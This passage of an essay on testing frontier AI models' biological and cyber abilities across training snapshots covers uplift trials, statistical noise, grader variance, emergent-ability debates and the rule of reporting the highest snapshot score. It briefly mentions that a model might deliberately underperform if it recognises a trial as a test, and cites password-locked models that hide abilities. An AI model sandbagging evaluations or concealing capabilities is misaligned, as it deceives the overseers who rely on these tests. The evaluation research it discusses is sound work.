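An outsider can still compare successive released models. On the first of Anthropic's two virus-acquisition tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 scored 0.85 in August and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 in September, with each score taken from the best of five attempts. These scores show that Anthropic's released models were improving at this task. But they come from finished models, one of them from a different product line, so they cannot show whether the skill came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, or whether it was still growing when training stopped.

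Even scores in a series like this can be hard to compare. Anthropic originally gave Opus 4 a score of 0.72 on the second task, which it described as the highest across various snapshots. Four months later, it gave the same model 0.75. The difference is small, but it is a quarter of the 12-point gain that would have taken the original score to 0.84. A reader who didn't know which snapshot produced each score couldn't tell whether the model, the grading or the choice of version had changed. More recent comparisons are also between products. For example, in its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests.

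Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic considers some thresholds and results on weapons too sensitive to publish, and shares its complete assessment with outside testers instead. A detailed record of which training stage improved a model's weapons skills might also help someone trying to build a model with those skills.

That argument is much weaker for automated AI research, where the company already publishes detailed scores. It reported, for instance, that Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 20.4 out of 45 difficult software problems. If that number is safe to publish, the equivalent numbers for three earlier snapshots probably are too. The company more likely omits them because most readers want to know about the released model, and explaining half a dozen unfinished versions would lengthen an already long document.

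The omission matters because Anthropic says that trends during training inform its decisions. Outsiders can compare the final scores with the company's conclusions, but they cannot check whether it read the trends correctly. Publishing the trend data would take little space. For each snapshot and test, a reader would need the score, the share of training completed, the snapshot it was trained from, the kind of safety training it had, and the thinking mode, tools and number of attempts used in the test.

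## Which tests can be repeated on every snapshot

Some tests of a snapshot need only computer time, while others need new groups of people and months of work. Developers tend to run the slowest tests on one snapshot and then argue that the result also holds for the model they release.

### What each kind of test takes

Anthropic used the full range of tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roughly in order of how hard they are to repeat, they were:

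| Test | What it involved | Who or what judged the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice biology questions | Virology and laboratory skills | A program |
| Hacking challenges | 33 challenges, up to 30 attempts each | A program, with some checks by staff |
| Long agentic biology task | 13 subtasks in acquiring a virus | Automated scoring |
| Simulated networks | Three networks of 25 to 50 machines, up to five attempts each | Whether the model extracted specific data |
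| Open-ended biology questions | 33 questions about biological weapons | Outside experts, by hand |
| Expert red-teaming | Three days of probing by specialists | The specialists, in a written report |
| Uplift trials | 12 hours of work per participant | Outside graders with a detailed rubric |

The first four tests can run on every snapshot because no one has to read each answer. In a hacking challenge, for example, the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and a program checks whether it has the right one. A full round takes up to 30 attempts at each of 33 challenges and 5 at each of 3 simulated networks, or 1,005 attempts in total. This takes a lot of computing, but it can run overnight or alongside other tests. Testers can save some of that computing by starting with the easier tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 4 of 13 medium tasks, so Anthropic did not run the hardest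 ones.

Even with these tests, staff have to read a sample of transcripts to see how the model solved the challenges. In one challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the file system for the flag instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If a later snapshot learned to do this in many challenges, its score would rise without any improvement in hacking.

Hand grading makes a test much harder to repeat. Running the 33 open-ended questions on six snapshots in two thinking modes would give the experts 396 answers to grade. Anthropic also found that hand grading made the results vary somewhat, so a small change between snapshots might come from the graders.

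Expert red-teaming is also harder to compare across snapshots. Specialists from Deloitte, a consulting firm, held long conversations with the model and wrote a report, with no pass mark, on whether releasing it with the existing safeguards would add meaningful risk. The same specialists could question the next snapshot, but they would already know which questions had exposed mistakes, and two written reports are harder to compare than two scores.

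Uplift trials are the hardest to repeat. Participants who have spent two days on a task can't come to it fresh with a later snapshot, so each snapshot needs new participants. Several snapshots could share a control group (people working without the model), but only if the task and conditions stayed the same.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a trial can get. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, tested how much one unreleased model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 participants. The participants produced about 700 plans, since some planned once without the model and then revised their plan with it. Each plan received at least four expert evaluations,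 so testing a single version of the model took roughly 2,800 evaluations.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that large studies with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse. A developer that started one on a mid-run snapshot might get the results after training had finished. Smaller trials are faster.

### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet uplift trials

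Anthropic ran two controlled trials to test whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One used external participants from the company Sepal, and the other used Anthropic staff. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a complete plan, which Deloitte then graded. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of the model without safeguards.

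The uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it:

| Participants | Without the model | With the model | Uplift | Uplift if every assisted plan had scored 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External | 24% | 50% | 2.1x | 4.2x |
| Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that, in a trial under real-world conditions, an uplift of 2.8x or less would keep the risk acceptable and 5x or more would add significant risk. A written plan is a much weaker test because it leaves out laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence, but Anthropic applied a similar limit to be cautious. The model's uplift was 2.1x, below the 2.8x threshold.

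The upper bound could not have been reached. With control groups at 24% and 27%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only about 4x. The lower bound could have been reached, but only if the assisted groups had averaged 67% and 76%. Anthropic had also registered a separate alarm level in advance, an average of 80% in the assisted group. One staff member scored 91%, but no participant in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

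The uplift ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the external control group had scored 18% instead of 24%, the same 50% score with the model would have been a 2.8x uplift, right at the limit. Developers comparing snapshots should look at the assisted scores as well as the ratios.

### Carrying the result over to the final model

Anthropic ran these trials on an earlier snapshot and did not repeat them on the final model. Instead, it checked that the final model's scores on all the automated tests fell within the distribution of the earlier snapshot's scores. It did much the same a year later for Claude Opus 4.6. It ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots, including the final one, but ran the uplift trials and expert red-teaming on an earlier helpful-only snapshot because they took longer. It then compared the automated scores and concluded that the earlier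 snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to those of the released model.

This inference relies on the unstated assumption that two snapshots with similar automated scores will help people by similar amounts. That is fairly plausible for late snapshots of one training run, because they share most of their training. If one knows how to grow a virus in cell culture, the other probably does too. The assumption also doesn't have to hold exactly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, uplift would have had to rise by a third, from 2.1x to 2.8x, to change the conclusion.

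However, a third may not be a wide margin. In a table of published trials, Vaccaro and colleagues list a second result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting acquisition plans, from Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4. That trial found an uplift of 1.5x, which was not statistically significant. The gap between 1.5x and 2.1x is proportionally slightly larger than the gap between 2.1x and 2.8x. Differences in participants or procedure, and chance, may explain much of the gap between the two Claude 3.7 Sonnet results, but if two trials of the same model can differ this much, trials of two slightly different snapshots could too.

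The check on automated scores can also miss a small improvement spread across many tests. Suppose the earlier snapshot scored between 60% and 70% in repeated runs of each of six tests, and the final model scores 69% on all six. Every score is within the range, but six scores near the top of it suggest that the final model is somewhat better. A developer should look at the direction of the differences as well as whether each score is within the range.

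### When similar scores do not mean similar help

The premise is weakest when the automated tests are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to be informative. Anthropic considered one of its sets of laboratory questions saturated when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Opus 4.6, the automated biology tests for Anthropic's higher threshold were largely saturated, and the company said they no longer helped to rule that threshold out. It relied mainly on uplift trials and red-teaming. But those had used an earlier snapshot, so Anthropic still depended on automated tests to compare that snapshot with the released model.

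A test that can't rule out a threshold can still distinguish between snapshots. On the virology questions with images, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, far above the expert average of 22%. That score can't show that the model is less capable than an expert, but a snapshot that scored 60% would clearly be different. On one of the long virus-acquisition tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 out of 1. Two snapshots that both score 0.90 may still differ in skills that the task is too easy to measure. To compare snapshots, developers need tests on which models still score well below the maximum, even if there is no agreed score that indicates danger.

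A change in how the model explains things can also break the link between what it can do alone and what people can do with its help. People using a model often do worse than the model working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a range of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often did better still. The researchers conclude that the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

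Suppose a model can produce 80% of a good plan by itself, and users get 60% of that into their own plans. Their average score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, a 2x uplift over a control group that scores 24%. Later fine-tuning then teaches the model to ask what the user has already tried and to point out mistakes. Users now get 85% of what the model can produce into their plans, and their average rises to 68%, a 2.8x uplift. The model's own score on automated tests could still be 80%. Late fine-tuning often aims at this kind of helpfulness, so it could plausibly change uplift between the snapshot used in a trial and the final model.

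The Amazon study gives some evidence that the quality of a model's instructions is a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of cases for chemical weapons and 68% for radiological ones. A developer who saw only these ratings would have had no reason to treat the two fields differently, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological field. They counted uplift as material only if there was a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of a measure's range for both new and revised plans, so this yes-or-no result may exaggerate the difference between the fields.

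In at least one field in the same study, the model's effects on writing a plan from scratch and on revising an existing plan were statistically significant and in opposite directions. A trial in which people only write new plans could therefore miss or overstate the danger when people already have a plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, lists other choices that can change the result, including whether participants are trained to use AI, whether they can ask several models to check each other's work, and whether safeguards are on.

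A new product feature can have a similar effect. If trial participants used the snapshot through a simple chat window, but the released model can search the scientific literature and run analyses for an hour without supervision, the trial measured a different kind of help from the kind the released model can give. Automated tests will detect the change only if they include the new feature.

The written trial is also a substitute for laboratory work, which adds another step to the inference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled reconstructing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the whole workflow, which was not significantly different from the rate in the group without them. The assisted group had higher success rates on four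 of the five tasks, and a statistical model suggested that its members were more likely to get through intermediate steps. So the models may have helped somewhat, but much less than their strong scores on biology questions would suggest.

A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had too few participants for statistically significant results. It recommends that future studies focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance. Knowing how a model helps would also be useful for comparing snapshots. If a trial showed that a model helped mainly by diagnosing failed experiments, testers could write an automated test of that skill and run it on every later snapshot. Similar scores would then be better evidence of similar uplift.

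### Uplift across model generations

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that uplift had not risen steadily from one model to the next, as it should have if it closely followed improving automated scores. In Anthropic's trials with experts, uplift rose from 1.82x for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97x for Opus 4.5, just below the 2x level that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. Over the same three models, the virology scores in the paper's table rose from about 35% to 38% and then 42%.

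This is a direct warning against inferring uplift from benchmark scores, but the evidence is weak. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the reversal could be due to chance. They also note that a model might deliberately underperform if it recognised the trial as a test. The contrast with automated scores is also less clear in Anthropic's own figures. On the harder version of its virology questions, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. On one of the virus-acquisition tasks, the score fell from 0.845 to 0.79. A developer using those two tests to predict uplift would have expected little change or a slight fall, which is roughly what the trial found.

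The more lasting point in the paper is about which parts of an attack the tests cover. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement of the agent, formulation, delivery and avoiding detection. All the stages must succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, where each one assumes that the earlier stages have worked:

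P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of completing all the later stages. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. A model that only makes the planning certain to succeed raises this to 1%. A model that raises the later chance from 1% to 10% raises the overall chance to 5%, even if the planning doesn't improve. Existing tests mostly measure planning and parts of enhancement, while formulation and delivery have no agreed tests for AI models. Two snapshots could therefore get the same score on every automated test but differ in how much they help at a stage where a little help would matter more.

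Physical work and hands-on skill currently limit several of the later stages, so two late snapshots are less likely to differ greatly. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools to weaken those limits.

### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose turning the hidden premise into an explicit forecast. Developers would collect uplift results for older models and fit a regression, an equation that relates them to the same models' benchmark scores:

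predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when that benchmark score rises by one point. For example, if a virology test had a β of 0.02, a snapshot that scored 10 points higher on it than the last one, with all other scores equal, would have a predicted uplift 0.2 higher. For each new snapshot, the developer would run the benchmarks and calculate the predicted uplift. It would run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passed a limit set in advance.

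This would clearly improve on checking whether scores fall within a range, because the developer would have to say which tests it expects to matter and by how much, and later trials could prove those expectations wrong. Each risk could also have its own equation, since working with a virus takes different skills from breaking into a network.

There is currently too little data to fit such an equation well. The January 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues contains only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks and scoring. Fitting an equation with five benchmarks would mean estimating five weights from those nine ratios. Three of the ratios are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.1x, 1.5x and 1.32x), but an equation based only on the model's benchmark scores would predict the same uplift for all three.

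Comparing models within the same trial looks more promising. Opus 4 helped more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both trials, though by different ratios. Their uplifts were 2.5x and 1.5x in one trial, and 1.82x and 1.32x in the virus-reconstruction trial. A regression that predicted the difference between two models in the same trial would avoid some of the variation caused by tasks and participants.

Applying an equation based on released models to unfinished ones would still be risky, because unfinished models may do well on the benchmarks but be much worse at holding a useful conversation. Developers could check whether the equation holds for them by including at least two snapshots from the same run in one trial, with a shared control group. Anthropic may already have some of this data, since it tested various snapshots in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, but it published only the results for "a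 variant" of the model.

The best time for a spot check is after a change meant to affect the danger itself. After finding radiological uplift, Amazon trained its model further to address the problem and updated its content filters. When it retested the model under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the limits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the first round of grading in future studies, with human experts checking the scores. Repeating a trial would then take much less work, if the AI graders were first shown to be accurate by comparison with fully human grading.

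## Telling a real change from noise

Two snapshots with exactly the same ability will usually get different scores on the same test. A developer who sees a score rise from 40% to 48% needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Five things can produce one:

- The test has few tasks, and they happen to suit one snapshot better than another equally good set would.
- The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.
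- The grader makes mistakes.
- Someone has changed the test software, for example the tools the model can use.
- Skills fluctuate from one snapshot to the next, as each training step improves some answers and spoils others.

### Standard errors and paired comparison

The standard error covers the first two kinds of noise. It is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. If a snapshot attempts n independent tasks once each and solves a share p of them, then

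SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the difference between snapshots A and B, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

By convention, a difference between two snapshots' scores is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Two equally able snapshots would produce a difference that large only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an older snapshot solves 80 of the 200 tasks in a test (40%) and a newer one solves 96 (48%). The standard error is about 3.5 points for each score and 4.9 points for the difference. The 8-point gain is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could well be due to chance.

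This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. But both snapshots attempted the same 200, and the results might look like this:

| | Newer snapshot solves | Newer snapshot fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older snapshot solves | 70 | 10 |
| Older snapshot fails | 26 | 94 |

The snapshots agree on 164 tasks, so the whole difference comes from the other 36. If the newer snapshot gains b tasks and loses c, the paired standard error is

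SE_paired = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 26 and c = 10, the standard error is 2.9 points. The 8-point gain is now 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The paired comparison needs no extra testing, only a record of the result on each task. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because developers tend to publish only total scores.

Repeated attempts reduce the noise from random answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the luck of which questions are in the test. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates the smallest difference between two typical models that would be significant:

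| Method | Smallest significant difference |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

More attempts don't help if there are too few tasks. In an example from Miller with no randomness in the answers, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Tests of dangerous abilities are often far smaller. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 33 hacking challenges. With that many tasks, the paired standard error in the example above would be about 7 points, and only a gain of 14 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. Similar tasks add even less information. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for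 this similarity tripled the standard error.

A developer who wants to show that a snapshot has *not* become more dangerous needs a different test. Suppose the newer snapshot had gained only 1 point, with a paired standard error of 2.9. That gain is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +7, so a real gain of 5 points is quite possible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which set, before the test, the largest difference that counts as no change. With a bound of 5 points, the developer could claim equivalence only if the whole interval lay between −5 and +5. Anthropic's check that the final Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within an earlier snapshot's range would be more convincing if it used equivalence bounds.

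### Graders and test software

Many developers use AI models to grade answers that a simple program can't check. Messing (2026) measured the effect of grader choice in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three AI graders judged 141 responses from a general safety test, and differences between the graders' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources of variance were 53% to 70% too small. Adding test items does not fix this, because the same grader's biases affect every item.

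Comparing snapshots is easier than measuring one model's true score. If a grader scores both snapshots 5 points too high, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The error doesn't cancel if the grader gives higher scores to a certain style and later training has changed how the model writes. For example, if a grader gives higher scores to long, confident answers, a snapshot would appear to have improved at biology when it had only become wordier.

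An AI grader can be inconsistent even when its settings are fixed. Developers often set a grader's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that graders at this setting still changed some verdicts between runs. Of 15 expected orderings of pairs of models, 12 held in every run of the main grader, but only 8 held for every grader. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), one grader's results moved by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures but by more than 5 points when the researchers changed the format of its prompt. The format had a different effect with another pair of models, so developers can't apply a standard correction.

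Changes in the test software are harder to notice. Messing cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that differences in computing infrastructure alone could cause accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature zero. But a developer still has the old snapshots and can retest them. Suppose an old snapshot scored 40% with the old software and a new one scores 48% with the new software. If the old snapshot scores 46% with the new software, only 2 of the 8 points come from the model.

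*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also includes a null test, in which the researchers sample the same model twice and run the full comparison on the two sets of answers. If a developer repeats this test on a single snapshot and often finds an "improvement", the developer's error bars are too narrow.

### Fluctuation between neighbouring snapshots

All of these methods measure one snapshot more precisely, but a snapshot can be slightly better or worse than its neighbours. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, measured this variation on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on a set of science questions varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 snapshots of training. A developer who tested only two of those snapshots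 could have seen a rise or fall of up to that size.

The researchers defined noise as the standard deviation of the last n snapshots' scores, divided by the mean score. To check whether this captured luck in training more generally, they trained ten models that differed only in their random starting parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late snapshots also tended to vary more across these separately trained models (R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order). This is useful for frontier models because developers can test several late snapshots of one run, whereas none would train such a model ten times just to measure luck.

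Heineman and colleagues then tried averaging the scores of the last few snapshots. They used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Using the mean score across all 30 benchmarks, they predicted correctly for 68.9% of pairs with final snapshots alone, and for 71.3% when they averaged the snapshots of both the small and the large models. On many individual benchmarks, the gain was tiny or absent. Averaging also made it easier to tell partway through training which of two models would finish ahead.

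Wang gives a more striking example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. He compared two training runs that started from the same snapshot. With one answer per problem, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is only weak evidence that they differed. When he averaged each problem's results over five consecutive snapshots, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence.

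For the same number of attempts, it is often better to spread them over several snapshots than to repeat them on one. Suppose that neighbouring snapshots truly differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that random answers add 2 points of noise to each full round of the test. Then five rounds have these standard errors:

- five rounds on one snapshot: √(1² + 2²/5) ≈ 1.3 points
- one round on each of five neighbouring snapshots: √((1² + 2²)/5) = 1 point

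Averaging can also understate a model's current ability, which is a problem for safety testing. If ability is rising by 1 point per snapshot, the average of the last five is 2 points below the latest, and a sudden jump in the latest snapshot would raise the average by only a fifth of the jump. A developer should therefore use the average to estimate the trend but also look at the newest score by itself.

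A smooth curve of scores can still be imprecise. As Wang points out, a developer who tests every snapshot on the same questions can't see how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen. If the test's 500 problems happen to suit the model's training data, they will do so at every point on the curve.

These studies used general benchmarks, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities may fluctuate more or less than scores on those benchmarks. Developers could measure this directly by testing several snapshots from late in training that had the same kind of fine-tuning.

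### Two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two snapshots of the same frontier model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first snapshot completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A newer snapshot completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

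The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, but with so few attempts this could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p of 0.37. This means that if the nine successes and eleven failures were divided at random into two groups of ten, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer snapshot would have needed at least 9 successes to bring p below 0.05.

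The counts don't show that the snapshots are equally good, either. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each snapshot for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so that many attempts would take a lot of computing.

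AISI's other evidence also favours the newer snapshot, which completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier snapshot had never completed it, but AISI does not report the number of earlier attempts. If there were ten, the p-value for this difference alone is 0.21, and an exact test combining the two simulations gives about 0.07.

The number of steps completed is more informative than a pass or fail. The earlier snapshot completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. The May post charts the newer snapshot's average but does not give the number. If its four unfinished attempts also averaged 18 steps, its overall average would be about 26. The rise from 22 to 26 would then come entirely from the three extra completions,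 so it would not be independent evidence of improvement. The steps reached in unfinished attempts would be more informative, and AISI could easily publish them for each attempt.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks can't show whether a snapshot is better than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them every time, so a better snapshot couldn't score higher on those.

The newer snapshot was probably stronger, but these results leave the size of the improvement very uncertain. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. These counts alone don't establish that, but it is a sensible warning for anyone relying on tests of an early snapshot. All ten attempts in each group used the same simulated network, so more attempts on it could show only that the newer snapshot was better at attacking that network.

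### How steady improvement can look sudden

Long tasks can also make gradual progress look like a jump. If a task needs 32 successes in a row, and the model succeeds at each step with probability r, independently of the others, then

P(complete) = r³²

A per-step reliability of 90% gives a completion rate of about 3%, compared with 19% at 95% reliability and 52% at 98%. A developer who tracked only completed attacks would see almost none at first and then a sharp rise, even though per-step reliability had improved by 8 percentage points.

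By this formula, completion rates of 30% and 60% on "The Last Ones" correspond to per-step reliabilities of 96.3% and 98.4%. But the real steps are unlikely to be equally hard. At a constant 96.3%, the model would complete about 18 steps on average before failing or finishing, but the earlier Mythos Preview snapshot averaged 22. The failures may have been concentrated at a few hard steps late in the attack, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. If they were, one new skill could greatly raise the completion rate, and the jump would reflect a real change in capability.

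The same thing happens with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task with independent attempts, it rises like this:

| Success on one attempt | pass@10 | pass@30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

When the chance of success on one attempt rises from 1% to 5%, pass@30 rises from 26% to 79%. A rise from 10% to 50% barely changes it, although the model has become five times as reliable. Pass@30 is therefore useful for detecting the first signs of an ability but poorly suited to measuring its later growth.

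It can also be very noisy. A tester who makes n attempts and sees c successes can estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 30 attempts and no successes, the estimate of pass@10 is zero. One lucky success raises it to 33%, and a second raises it to 56%. Developers should keep the number of successes on each task, since a change from zero to one is much less impressive than a change from 0% to 33%.

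### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps in language models' performance come from the models or from how people score them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The paper considered all-or-nothing scoring as a possible explanation, but on three tasks the jump remained under measures that gave partial credit.

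In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that abilities usually seem to appear suddenly because of the choice of measure. If a model must get every token of a long answer right, its score behaves as in the 32-step attack, and a smooth rise in accuracy per token looks like a sudden new ability. When they scored the same outputs with measures that change in proportion to accuracy per token, they found smooth and predictable progress.

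Critics replied that a smoother measure may not capture the ability that matters. One such measure, token edit distance, counts how many tokens must be changed to correct an answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on unscrambling words. The edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off, and it was a poor guide to how often the model got the whole word right.

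*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is closer to snapshot testing because it examined snapshots from within training runs. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, it measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the error in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve noticeably only after the model's loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. This is good evidence against the claim that continuous measures always remove the jump. But loss is not a dependable warning sign either. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do on unfamiliar data.

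Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, that some jumps depend on luck in training. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting conditions among models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

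The researchers found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The split remained when they used a continuous measure. These experiments suggest that a pilot run can miss an ability that the full run acquires, even with the same recipe. They compare separate training runs of fairly small models, so they don't show how often a frontier model will suddenly gain a dangerous ability.

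An attacker succeeds only by completing the whole attack, so the rise from 3% to 52% is a real increase in danger even if it comes from smooth progress. The per-step score is more useful as a warning because it starts to rise while the completion rate is still close to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming that an ability appeared suddenly, including using a continuous score, separating results for easy and hard tasks, and trying different prompts. If a jump remains after all these checks and also appears in the neighbouring snapshots, the developer has good reason to believe that the model changed.

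## Using the highest score from any snapshot

A developer that tests six snapshots gets six scores on the same test to compare with one threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's snapshots had different strengths, and Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score any variant had reached, which it called a conservative approach.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compiled the scores of all the snapshots into its assessment, which can be more informative than using only the highest score. Suppose one set of six scores is 51, 44, 45, 43, 46 and 44, and another is 51, 50, 50, 49, 51 and 50. Both have a maximum of 51, but the second set is much better evidence that the model has reached 50.

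Anthropic has not applied the rule consistently since then. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported the highest score on each automated chemical and biological test as an estimate of the model's "capabilities ceiling". It did the same for Claude Opus 5. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic instead ran each test on only one version: an earlier helpful-only snapshot for tests where refusals were likely to lower the score, and the final model for the rest. It did not directly compare the two versions but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

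The rule is also of little use for uplift trials and expert red-teaming, which usually test only one snapshot. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose that snapshot using automated scores and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed.

### Whether a lost ability can return

The main argument for the rule is that an ability seen in one snapshot may still be present in the final model, even if that model scores lower. Later training may have hidden the ability or weakened it slightly, and someone with the model's parameters might restore it with much less effort than it took to create.

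Experiments on deliberately hidden abilities support this. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and training on one kind of task could also restore abilities on others.

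Removing knowledge from a model is harder than hiding it, and the methods tested in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) mostly failed to remove it. After using these methods to try to make a model forget a set of facts, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on others that it could not have worked out from the first group. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information was still in its parameters.

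Knowledge that a model never learned is much harder to add than suppressed knowledge is to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data. The resulting models withstood over ten times as much retraining on the subject as models whose knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining by existing methods. A high score in an earlier snapshot suggests that the model learned the skill, so a low score later is less reassuring than if every snapshot had scored low.

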